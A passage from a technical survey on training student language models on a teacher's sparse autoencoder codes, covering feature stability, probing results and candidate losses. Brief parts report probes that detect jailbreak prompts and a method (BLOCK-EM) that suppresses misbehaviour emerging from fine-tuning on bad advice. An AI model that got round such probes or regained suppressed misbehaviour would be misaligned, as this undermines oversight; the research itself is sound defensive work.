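where $M_{\text{alive}}$ is the number of features that are not dead. They counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The table applies this rule to a concept that appears once in ten million tokens.

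| Features | Dead | Alive | Even chance at about | A concept at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million | 10 times too rare |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 4 times too rare |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million | just common enough |

Even the largest dictionary would have only a slightly better than even chance of including the concept. If a skill depends on ten such concepts, and each has an independent 55% chance of being included, the chance that the dictionary contains all ten is 0.25%. The concept would be about 150 times too rare for the dictionary of 65,536 features in the earlier example. It would appear about 100 times in a billion tokens of student training data, each time with a code that has no label for it. The test for dead features is also unreliable at this frequency, because a working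 feature that fires on average once in ten million tokens has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of that size.

A dictionary can lack a feature for a concept but still represent it through a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for features that respond to each of 1,500 two-word phrases. They tested a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses sparse features to predict a feed-forward sublayer's output from its input. The transcoder's best candidate fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best single neuron almost never did. Yet probes that used neurons detected the phrases with an average AUC of 0.988. (The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a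 random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) A student could likewise receive a rare concept through several labels, but it would have to learn which combination matters.

Templeton and colleagues used similar text to train the teacher and the SAE, so it is unclear whether the SAE's features depend on how often a concept appears in the teacher's training data or in the SAE's. If it is the SAE's, a provider could add features for law or chemistry by training the SAE on more text about those subjects.

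### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary also splits features from a smaller one into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A student trained on the largest dictionary would receive one or more of the eleven labels, but no label for San Francisco in general. It would also see fewer examples of each narrower feature. If the city came up at one token in 100,000, a billion tokens would contain 10,000 examples, or about 900 per feature if they were divided evenly.

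Some features are narrower than their descriptions suggest. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a Gemma 2 9B feature that seemed to represent mentions of living rooms. It detected the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts, but the AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and the feature did not fire on the French phrase at all. A student that learned this feature faithfully would also miss French mentions of living rooms. Many of Sonnet's features, however, do respond to the same concept in several languages.

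Absorption, in which a general feature stops firing wherever a more specific one can take its place, produces a similar false label. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe an example from earlier work by Chanin and co-authors, with one feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The general feature may not fire on "lion", because training favors activating one feature over two. The student's target would then include "starts with L" at "lamp" but not at "lion", and the student would have to learn an exception that the teacher may not make.

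Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent feature absorption and splitting. They contain several nested dictionaries, and the smallest has to reconstruct the activation on its own, so its features need to stay general. Martin-Linares and Ling report that this design showed substantially less absorption and splitting than other SAE designs in benchmark tests on Gemma-2-2B.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether large enough dictionaries settle on a final set of units. They moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some features improved the smaller SAE's performance, so they carried information it had lacked. Others could only replace features that behaved similarly. Leask and colleagues also trained SAEs on the decoder directions of other SAEs, and found that features of a large dictionary often break down into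 combinations of features from a smaller one. A wider dictionary therefore gives the student some new information and relabels some that a smaller dictionary already captured, but its labels are no closer to being elementary.

### Dead and dense features

Dead features do little harm to a student model. Their strength is always zero, so they add no false labels, but they make a dictionary look larger than it is. A provider could remove them before publishing the codes.

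Dense features, which fire on a large share of tokens, are harder to judge. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found in a 2025 report of negative results that both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have them, and that many seem to have no clear meaning. The usual JumpReLU penalty counts active features and doesn't distinguish between one feature that fires on half of all tokens and fifty that fire on 1% each. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each feature's firing frequency $p_i$, which amounts to a penalty proportional to

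$$\sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right),$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency above which the second term dominates. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the single dense feature costs 3.0 and the fifty rare ones cost 0.55 in total. This change removed most dense features for a small loss of reconstruction accuracy.

Splitting the dense features may not have made the dictionary more faithful. A reader asked whether these features might be parts of something the model uses constantly, and whether splitting them might make the description worse. Smith and colleagues agreed that this was plausible. The question matters for a student because dense features take up much of the code. Twenty features that each fire on 40% of tokens would fill an average of eight of the 64 labels per token, and the student's trainer couldn't tell whether those eight were important or an artefact of the SAE's training.

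### Different seeds find different features

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of a feed-forward sublayer in Pythia-160M, a small open model. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed for their starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired the features one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible on average. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. (Parallel directions have a cosine similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0.)

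By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while wider dictionaries and more active features reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones.

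Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Whether a student gets a label for something so specialised may therefore depend on the random seed the provider used to train the SAE. A label keeps the same meaning throughout the student's training as long as the provider keeps the same SAE, but many labels will change or disappear if the provider retrains it.

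Some of this instability probably arises because a feature need not be a single direction. According to a note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a linear representation can include features with several dimensions, as long as they can be added to other features and scaled in intensity. Suppose a teacher represents the time of year as a point on a circle. A dictionary with directions at 0°, 120° and 240° can describe every point on the circle exactly, and so can one with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. The first describes the point at 30° as 1.15 times its 0° direction plus 0.58 times its 120° direction, and the second describes it as 1.15 times its 60° direction plus 0.58 times its 300° direction. No direction in one dictionary has a similarity above 0.5 to any in the other, so the two would appear to share nothing. For a student trained only on which directions are active, the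 labels would also change abruptly at certain dates, even though the teacher's state moves smoothly round the circle.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this kind of ambiguity in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them, which they call stable, or in almost none, which they call unstable. Each SAE's unstable features were concentrated in a lower-dimensional subspace than its stable ones, and this subspace was similar across seeds. In a test on artificial data with known features in a low-dimensional space, the SAEs found the space but not the individual features.

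Unstable features also mattered less on average. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstructions, four unstable ones for every stable one because unstable features fire less often. Removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned parts of words in 38.9% of cases, against 11.3% for stable features. These results are reassuring for a student that needs general ability. They are weaker evidence about specialised skills, because the damage was averaged over general text, where something like the Supreme Court feature would hardly affect the average.

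A provider could make its labels more reproducible by combining several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from differently seeded SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built new SAEs from the features that recurred most often. After brief tuning, the new SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. Selecting features this way would tend to drop interpretable ones that only one run had found.

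In feed-forward layers, some features may also be stable because they match a single neuron. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders with 32,000 features, about 7,600 of the 9,800 features that recurred across seeds matched one. With a million features, only 10,500 of 22,000 did, so neurons explain a much smaller share of the stability in wide dictionaries.

All these counts depend on a rule for deciding when two features are the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the obvious rules can disagree completely. Two features can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. To compare firing patterns, they use

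$$\rho(f, g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f g]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f^2]\;\mathbb{E}[g^2]}},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the strengths of the two features at the same token. If a feature splits into eleven equal parts that never fire together, each part has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{11}$, or 0.30, to the original. A threshold of 0.7 would reject all eleven, although together they cover the original exactly. The same threshold would accept a general feature that had lost 40% of its energy (its average squared strength) to a more specific one, since $\sqrt{0.6}$ is 0.77.

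Suvorikova and colleagues therefore divide each feature's energy among all its possible counterparts in the other dictionary in the way that minimises the total mismatch. In idealised cases, an eleventh of the split feature's energy goes to each part, while 60% of the absorbed feature's energy goes to its successor and 40% to the feature that replaced it. In tests on four language models, low-energy features accounted for a substantial part of the mismatch between seeds in larger dictionaries. If a provider retrained its SAE and released both the old and new codes for the same text, a student's trainer could use the method to translate old labels into new ones.

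### The core of 197 features

Martin-Linares and Ling looked for features that remain useful when everything around them is retrained. They worked on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with Matryoshka SAEs of about 65,000 features. After training an SAE, they gave each feature in its smallest nested dictionary the score

$$A_j = Q_{0.99}\big(\,|\,f_j\; g \cdot \bar d_j\,|\,\big).$$

Here $f_j$ is the feature's strength, $\bar d_j$ is its decoder direction scaled to length 1, and $g$ is the gradient of Gemma's next-token loss with respect to the activation. The product estimates how much the feature affects the loss at one token, and $Q_{0.99}$ is the 99th percentile over the sampled tokens. They kept the smallest set of features that made up 90% of the total score, froze their encoder directions, and retrained everything else from scratch. After seven cycles, 197 features were in both of the last two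 selections.

A student trained only on this core would receive 0.3% of the dictionary. The 90% threshold applies only to the smallest nested dictionary, and the overlap of two selections may cover less than either, so the threshold doesn't show that the core carries 90% of what matters to Gemma. The scoring rule also excludes rare features. If a feature fires on fewer than 1% of the sampled tokens, the 99th percentile of its effect is zero, however important it is where it fires. These cycles used 320 active features per token, so the average feature in a dictionary of this size fires on only 0.49% of tokens. The student would therefore learn about very common properties, most of which it would probably learn from ordinary text anyway.

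The core isn't an especially compact target either. Martin-Linares and Ling didn't limit how many core features could be active at once, so a token could need up to 197 strengths. At one byte each, that is more than the 155 bytes for 64 features with labels in the earlier example. Being selected in two successive cycles is also weaker evidence of stability than being found again from a new seed, because the last cycle started with the encoder directions from the previous selection. The core might still help keep some labels constant when a provider retrains its SAE.

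### Probes on features and on raw activations

The usable-information argument discussed earlier suggests that a learner might need fewer examples if it learns from features instead of raw activations. No one seems to have tested this with student language models, but Kantamneni and colleagues did with probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another, and used the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B for their main results. For each SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They trained the probes on raw activations with five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

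Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on separate test data. This avoided the bias towards SAE features that would come from trying many SAEs and reporting the best. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe scored best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

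Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAE probes in harder conditions, where readable features might have helped more. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. For flipped labels, they compared one SAE probe with logistic regression, because the validation labels were wrong too. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

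Features did help in one case, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in which many of the original labels seem to be wrong. Where a majority vote of three language models disagreed with the original label, a single feature matched the vote considerably more often than the raw probe did. Using the feature alone apparently kept the classifier from learning the dataset's mistakes.

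An SAE probe loses information twice, first when the SAE encodes the activation and again when the researcher keeps only 128 features, so these comparisons don't show exactly where the features fall short. Smith and colleagues separated the two losses. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on different datasets and on new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A linear probe on raw activations was almost perfect even on the new data, with an AUC above 0.999. Probes on about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new data.

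Smith and colleagues then trained the same kind of linear probe on the full SAE reconstructions. Its AUC was 0.0018 lower than with raw activations on familiar test data, and 0.048 lower on the new data. This is the most direct evidence that a sparse code can lose information that matters, and a test on familiar data would hardly have shown it. Further SAE training on chat data reduced the gap on the new data to 0.039, so better-chosen training text recovered about a fifth of the loss.

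Interpretability researcher Sam Marks replied that sparse probes don't test whether an SAE is complete. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly, he argued, a classifier restricted to a few features might not generalise better than one that used the whole vector. In his view, the experiments tested whether depending on only a few concepts helps a classifier, which isn't a question about SAEs in particular. This is a good objection to judging completeness from the probes on 20 or 128 features. It doesn't apply to the probes on full reconstructions, which could use everything the SAE had kept.

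The DeepMind researchers said that the probe results were only one reason for their pessimism about SAEs, along with absorption, missing features and failures on other tasks. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that it was still reasonable to work on more ambitious kinds of SAE, but that this was different from believing that current SAEs are great.

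Newer SAE designs had made little difference to probing by early 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs, and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. They also tested SAE probes that combined features from every token of a prompt. These beat probes on raw activations that used only the last token on 19.6% of 60 tasks, but that share fell to 8.7% when the raw probes had a comparable way to use all tokens.

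Another participant in the discussion with Marks suggested testing whether features predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of whether they match a human-defined category. That would be closer to what distillation requires, because the teacher may represent something slightly different from the dataset's definition of "harmful intent", and a student meant to imitate the teacher has to learn the teacher's version.

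## Choosing a training loss for sparse codes

Training a student on a teacher's sparse codes requires choosing how the student will produce a predicted code and how to measure its distance from the teacher's. The measure matters more here than for raw activations, because a student trained with ordinary squared error can learn to predict that no feature is active. Researchers have tried several losses, but no study seems to compare them on the same codes and the same student.

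### Reading a code out of the student

The student has a hidden state $h_S$ but no features. The trainer can add a learned head, a new layer that gives one number for each of the teacher's features:

$$z = V h_S + c.$$

With 65,536 features and a student that is 2,048 dimensions wide, $V$ has about 134 million parameters, which the trainer throws away after training. The alternative is to project the student's state to the teacher's width and pass it through the teacher's own SAE encoder, whose weights stay frozen:

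$$z = W_{\text{enc}}\, r(h_S) + b_{\text{enc}}.$$

If the teacher is 4,096 dimensions wide, the projection $r$ has only 8.4 million parameters. This approach requires the provider to release the encoder, which is useful here even to someone who has none of the teacher's raw activations. In both cases, $z$ holds the pre-activations, the values before ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU sets most of them to zero.

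The frozen encoder should help most with rare features. If a feature fires once in ten million tokens, a learned head gets about 100 positive examples of it in a billion tokens, and has to learn that feature's 2,048 weights from them. The frozen encoder already has the feature's direction, and every other feature helps to train the projection. But the encoder learned from the teacher's activations, and early in training the student's projected states will look nothing like those, so the codes may mean very little.

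A learned head can also have more than one layer. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder with one linear layer and a simple nonlinearity can't recover every sparse code from a vector with fewer dimensions than there are features, even where a better method could. In tests on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, networks with a hidden layer predicted the known codes better than a one-layer encoder did.

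The theorem is about recovering the true causes of an activation, but a student has the easier task of reproducing the teacher's code. That code is the output of a one-layer encoder, so a one-layer head could reproduce it exactly if the teacher's activation were linearly recoverable from the student's state. A narrower student can't preserve the full activation linearly, so a deeper head might help. But a powerful head might also compute the features itself and leave the student's state largely unchanged.

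### What to match

Write $f$ for the teacher's code, $\hat f$ for the student's predicted strengths and $A$ for the support. The trainer can regress the strengths,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \big(\hat f_i - f_i\big)^2,$$

or classify each feature as active or inactive, with $q_i$ as the student's probability that feature $i$ is active,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = -\sum_{i \in A} \log q_i \;-\; \sum_{i \notin A} \log(1 - q_i),$$

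or decode both codes and compare the resulting vectors,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}} = \Big\| \sum_{i=1}^{M} \big(\hat f_i - f_i\big)\, d_i \Big\|^2.$$

The decoded loss needs the provider's dictionary directions $d_i$. The other two need only the codes, if the student has a learned head.

A trainer using the decoded loss could also skip the predicted code and match the projected state $r(h_S)$ directly to the teacher's reconstruction $\hat x$. This would be the hint loss from FitNets with $\hat x$ in place of $x$. The sparse code would then only be a compact way to store $\hat x$, and any advantage over ordinary hints would have to come from what the SAE removed from $x$.

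### Why squared error rewards predicting zero

With 64 of 65,536 features active, 99.9% of the entries in $f$ are zeros. If every active feature has strength 1 and an untrained head predicts 0.1 for everything, the inactive features contribute about 655 to the squared error and the active ones about 52. Predicting zero everywhere reduces the total from about 707 to 64, a 91% improvement, even though the student has learned nothing about the text.

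To do better, the student has to learn when each feature is active, but squared error falls only slightly when it learns this partially. Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens with strength 1, and the student learns to recognise a type of token that makes up 1% of the total and includes every case where the feature fires. The feature is active on 10% of those tokens. This is substantial progress, but it reduces the squared error by only 10%, because the best prediction on those tokens is still 0.1. The cross-entropy for the same feature falls by 59%.

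The statistical reason, according to *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression* (2022), is that minimising squared error assumes the target is the prediction plus Gaussian noise, so the student can only predict a mean. If a feature's value is probably zero but possibly one, the student has to predict something like 0.1, which a threshold would then turn into zero. *Imbalance in Regression Datasets* (2024) shows that the problem extends beyond SAEs. When most targets in a regression dataset fall in one range, a neural network can end up predicting only values in that range.

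Giving more weight to errors on active features helps, but increasing the weight on the whole loss does not, because it leaves the balance between active and inactive features unchanged.

### Where the gradient stops

The nonlinearity causes a separate problem. If the student's strengths are $\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)$, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} 2\,(\hat f_i - f_i) & \text{if } z_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

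Suppose a feature has strength 2 in the teacher and the student's pre-activation is −0.1. The squared error is 4, but the gradient is zero, so training on this token doesn't help turn the feature on. If the student wrongly activates a feature, the gradient does push it down, so training can remove features directly but can't add them. Together with the pull towards zero, this could leave the student with no active features and no gradient to reactivate them.

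*GeoSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to a model of brain scans, notes that TopK also gives no gradient to features outside the $k$ largest. A student with $k = 64$ gets a gradient for at most 64 of its 65,536 outputs at each token. When training pushes a wrong feature out of the top 64, the feature with the next-highest pre-activation replaces it, whether or not that feature is active in the teacher.

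One successful use of a frozen SAE in training avoids this problem because it mostly lowers feature activations. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad advice in narrow domains and penalised a few features linked to broader misbehaviour whenever they moved past their original strength in the harmful direction. The penalty reduced the spread of the misbehaviour by about 93%, though the misbehaviour could return after prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers.

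SAE designers have dealt with missing gradients too, since a feature that never fires can't learn. Gao and colleagues used an auxiliary loss in which dead features try to reconstruct what the live ones left over,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \| e - \hat e \|^2, \qquad e = x - \hat x,$$

where $\hat e$ typically uses the 512 dead features with the highest pre-activations. With a weight of 1/32, it added about 10% to the computing cost. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the same loss to transcoders that divide a budget of active features among several layers. But an SAE needs this detour because nobody knows which dead feature ought to be active. A student's trainer does know, because the teacher's code lists the missing features.

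Rajamanoharan and colleagues' method for training JumpReLU thresholds would help in training a student only with features that are very nearly active, because it gives a gradient only inside a small window around the threshold. They chose a window width of 0.001 for activations scaled to a mean square of 1.

A simpler solution is to calculate the loss before the ReLU:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = \sum_{i \in A} (z_i - f_i)^2 + \sum_{i \notin A} \max(0, z_i)^2.$$

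A missing feature now gets a gradient however low its pre-activation is, and an inactive feature's pre-activation can take any value below zero. This version needs only the published code. The imbalance remains, with inactive features still outnumbering active ones by about a thousand to one.

### Classifying the support

Classification solves the gradient problem because the derivative of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$ with respect to $z_i$ is never exactly zero. The derivative is $q_i - 1$ for an active feature and $q_i$ for an inactive one, where $q_i$ is the sigmoid of $z_i$. It is largest in magnitude when the student assigns high probability to the wrong label.

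The imbalance remains but is milder. A head that initially predicts a 50% probability for every feature has a loss of about 45,000 nats per token. If it learns only that each feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, the loss falls to about 508 nats. The trainer can skip this stage by initializing every bias to −6.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.1%. The remaining 508 nats equal 732 bits, almost the same as the 728 bits needed to record one support, so nearly all of what is left to learn is which features are active.

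The softmax offers another way to classify. It makes the features compete for a total probability of one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \log \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A student can't predict that no features are active under this loss, because its probabilities must sum to 1. With 64 active features, the loss is lowest when each of them gets a probability of 1/64, and that minimum is 4.16 nats rather than zero. The softmax ranks features but doesn't indicate how many are active, so it suits TopK codes, where the number is fixed. The speech students described earlier also used a softmax for each codebook.

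*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* gives some evidence for this choice in language models. Tack and colleagues at Meta trained models to predict features of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, using the softmax loss on a few features selected at each token. They chose the features by their estimated effect on GPT-2's next-token loss, using a gradient-based score much like the one used to choose the core of 197 features. This made training 17.5% more sample-efficient than choosing the strongest features. A provider offering such labels would have to calculate them itself, because outsiders can't get the teacher's gradients.

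In the same study, a 69-million-parameter student did worse when it had to predict GPT-2's full hidden state. Tack and colleagues tried absolute error, squared error and cosine distance as losses. They suggest that the full state includes noisy components. This is one of the few direct comparisons between SAE features and raw activations as targets for a language model. But the classification loss may explain part of the features' advantage, since none of the raw-activation losses was a classification loss. The student also fed its predictions back into its own hidden states, and predicting features without this step reduced perplexity only modestly.

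Classification ignores strengths. If they matter, the trainer can add a squared error that covers only the teacher's active features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + \frac{\mu}{|A|} \sum_{i \in A} \big(\hat s_i - f_i\big)^2,$$

where $\hat s_i$ is a separate strength prediction and $\mu$ sets its weight. The zeros no longer affect the regression. It shouldn't stand alone, though, because a student could then predict every feature as active at its usual strength without any penalty for the false ones. *A step towards understanding why classification helps regression* (2023) studies the same combination outside SAEs, by sorting the targets into classes, adding a classification loss to the squared error and making the data progressively less balanced.

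### One code and two predictions

An example dictionary has four features in three dimensions. Features 1 and 2 are near-duplicates, like SmolLM2's features for menu markers, with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.96, 0.28, 0). Features 3 and 4 have directions (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The teacher's code is (2, 0, 0, 1).

One student predicts (0, 0, 0, 0). Another predicts (0, 2, 0, 1), which gets feature 4 right but replaces feature 1 with its near-duplicate, feature 2. For the classification losses, suppose each student assigns 90% probability to the features it predicts as active and 10% to the others, and that the softmax uses the same pre-activations.

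| Loss | Blank prediction | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on strengths | 5.00 | 8.00 |
| Yes-or-no classification | 4.82 | 4.82 |
| Softmax classification | 1.39 | 2.90 |
| Squared error after decoding | 5.00 | 0.32 |

The near miss gives almost the same vector as the teacher's reconstruction, but its squared error on the strengths is higher than the blank prediction's because both the missing feature and the wrong one add to the error. Yes-or-no classification scores the two predictions equally because each makes two confident mistakes. The softmax loss is higher for the near miss because it gives feature 1 a probability of only 0.6%, while the blank prediction gives every feature 25%.

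Decoding removes this penalty for confusing similar features, which could make a large difference in a dictionary where "San Francisco" has split into eleven features. But if the teacher's later layers depend on the small difference between features 1 and 2, the decoded loss barely penalizes the student for missing it. No published experiment seems to have trained a student with the decoded loss on SAE codes, so only the arithmetic supports its advantage here.

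### Sparse Representation Matching

The fullest test of sparse codes as a target for a different network comes from image classification. Tran, Gabbouj and Iosifidis (2021), in *Knowledge Distillation By Sparse Representation Matching*, worked with convolutional networks, whose hidden layers hold a vector for each position in a grid over the image. They call each position a pixel. For a pixel's vector $t$, their method computes a similarity to every direction $d_m$ in a learned dictionary and keeps the $k$ largest:

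$$u_m = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sigmoid}(t \cdot d_m + c) & \text{if it is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The dictionary learns to reconstruct $t$ from these numbers, so this is essentially a TopK SAE with the same directions in encoder and decoder. It is small compared with SAEs for language models. In most experiments it had twice as many directions as the layer had channels, and 2% of them were active at each pixel. For a layer with 512 channels, that would be 1,024 directions with about 20 active.

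Tran and colleagues considered training the student to reproduce these codes exactly, but decided that this was too restrictive, because it fixes the absolute position of every point in a high-dimensional space. Instead, they took two simpler labels from the codes. At each pixel $p$, the student has to name the teacher's strongest direction. Over the whole image, its average similarities have to match the teacher's average code:

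$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}} = \sum_p \mathrm{CE}\big(\arg\max_m u_{p,m},\; v_p\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = \mathrm{BCE}\Big(\tfrac{1}{P}\sum_p u_p,\; \tfrac{1}{P}\sum_p v_p\Big).$$

CE is cross-entropy, BCE is binary cross-entropy, and $P$ is the number of pixels. The vector $v_p$ holds the student's similarities to its own dictionary, which it learns at the same time, so this is a learned head. The losses use all these similarities, not just the $k$ largest, so every direction gets a gradient. After this stage, the student is trained by ordinary distillation from the teacher's softened outputs.

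On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the teacher had 7.1 million parameters and reached 75.09% accuracy. The student had 2.2 million parameters and a simpler design. It reached 67.64% without a teacher, 72.03% with FitNets, 73.27% with logit distillation and 74.73% with Sparse Representation Matching. These are averages over three runs, and the standard deviations for the three distilled students were between 0.20 and 0.27 points, so the 1.46-point lead over logit distillation is probably real. Some of the lead may come from extra training, since the student spent 160 additional epochs (passes through the data) learning the sparse labels, but FitNets had the same extra stage and did worse than logit distillation.

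Accuracy didn't depend much on the dictionary. It ranged from 73.71% to 74.73% across nine combinations of size and sparsity, always above the baseline of logit distillation without sparse labels. The choice of labels mattered far more, and only pixel and image labels together beat the baseline. Pixel labels alone gave 73.16%, about the same as the baseline. Image labels alone gave 53.50%, far below the student without a teacher, even with logit distillation afterward.

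The failure of the image labels suggests that the least detailed records a provider could offer, such as a list of the features active somewhere in a passage, may also be poor training targets. An average over an image omits where anything is, and training on it seems to have given the student a starting point too poor for later distillation to fix. The result may differ for language models, particularly if they also train on text from the beginning. Recording the strongest feature at each token would keep position information and take only two bytes per token with a dictionary of 65,536 features. On tokens with massive activations, however, that feature might be one of the arbitrary ones that an SAE uses to reconstruct the dominant direction.

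Another experiment compared what students had learned from FitNets and from the sparse labels before any logit distillation. Tran and colleagues first froze everything except the final classification layer and trained that layer on the ordinary labels. The FitNets student reached 69.95% and the sparse-label student 69.10%, so the hidden states from FitNets were slightly more useful without further training. When the whole network was trained on the ordinary labels instead, the FitNets student fell to 68.06%, barely above the student without a teacher, and the sparse-label student rose to 71.99%. The sparse labels apparently gave the student a better starting point, which a test on frozen states alone would not have shown. Anyone comparing feature targets for language models should therefore also test the students after further training.

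On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the advantage over good alternatives nearly disappeared. A ResNet-18 student had an error rate of 28.79% when trained with the sparse labels and 30.79% with logit distillation. But two other approaches were within 0.2 points of the sparse-label result. The best combination of other techniques under the same training schedule reached 28.84%, and a contrastive method trained for ten more epochs reached 28.62%.

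The largest gains came when the student had little data. Tran and colleagues finetuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNeXt-50 teacher on five specialised datasets and trained students from random weights. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18 students trained on five images per class.

| Dataset | No teacher | Logits | FitNets | Sparse labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 32.95 | 38.07 | 39.17 | 51.24 |
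| Birds | 11.55 | 25.53 | 26.50 | 34.67 |
| Cars | 5.00 | 11.37 | 12.36 | 26.63 |
| Indoor scenes | 9.04 | 14.61 | 13.72 | 21.18 |
| Faces | 4.98 | 10.69 | 11.49 | 29.31 |

The teacher's accuracy is the same as in the experiments with all the data, so it was apparently trained on the full training sets and had learned much more than the student could from its few images. This resembles training a student language model with little text about a specialised skill. When the student had the full training sets, the lead over FitNets was 19 points on flowers but almost zero on faces, and FitNets was slightly ahead on cars.

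The gains also depended on the student. For a smaller student with a different architecture, the sparse labels beat logit distillation by only 1 to 5 points with five images per class, and with the full data other methods were slightly ahead on three of the five datasets. FitNets did worse with that student, which reached 28.73% on flowers with five images per class, compared with 32.91% without a teacher. Sparse labels therefore seem less sensitive to a difference in architecture than squared error on full hidden states is.

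These experiments changed both the signal and the loss, since FitNets regresses raw vectors while the sparse labels turn the task into classification. Sorting vectors by their nearest direction might help even if the directions were random, so the results don't prove that a dictionary of meaningful features is necessary.

### SAE-FD

Zhang, Li and colleagues used an actual SAE and a language model in *SAE-FD*, but their aim was to stop the model from forgetting earlier tasks as it learned new ones. After each task, they ran the model on 200 examples and stored its activations. While the model learned later tasks, they ran it on the same examples and penalised differences from the stored activations. The teacher is therefore an earlier state of the student model.

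Both sets of activations go through the same frozen gated SAE, which has 32,768 features and reads the output of the last feed-forward sublayer. Student and teacher have the same width and started out identical, so the method needs no projection. If $g$ is the student's code before the ReLU and $g^*$ is the teacher's, the loss has a cosine term and a magnitude term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{g \cdot g^*}{\|g\|\,\|g^*\|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{mag}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} (g_i - g^*_i)^2.$$

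Zhang and colleagues use the values before the ReLU because inactive features would otherwise get no gradient. The cosine term keeps the overall direction of the code but doesn't constrain its length. The magnitude term keeps the strengths of features that were active in the teacher and leaves the others free for new tasks.

The combined loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\cos} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{mag}}$, has an adaptive weight. At each step, the method computes the weight that would make the distillation part a fixed share $\rho$ of the total,

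$$\lambda^* = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{FD}}},$$

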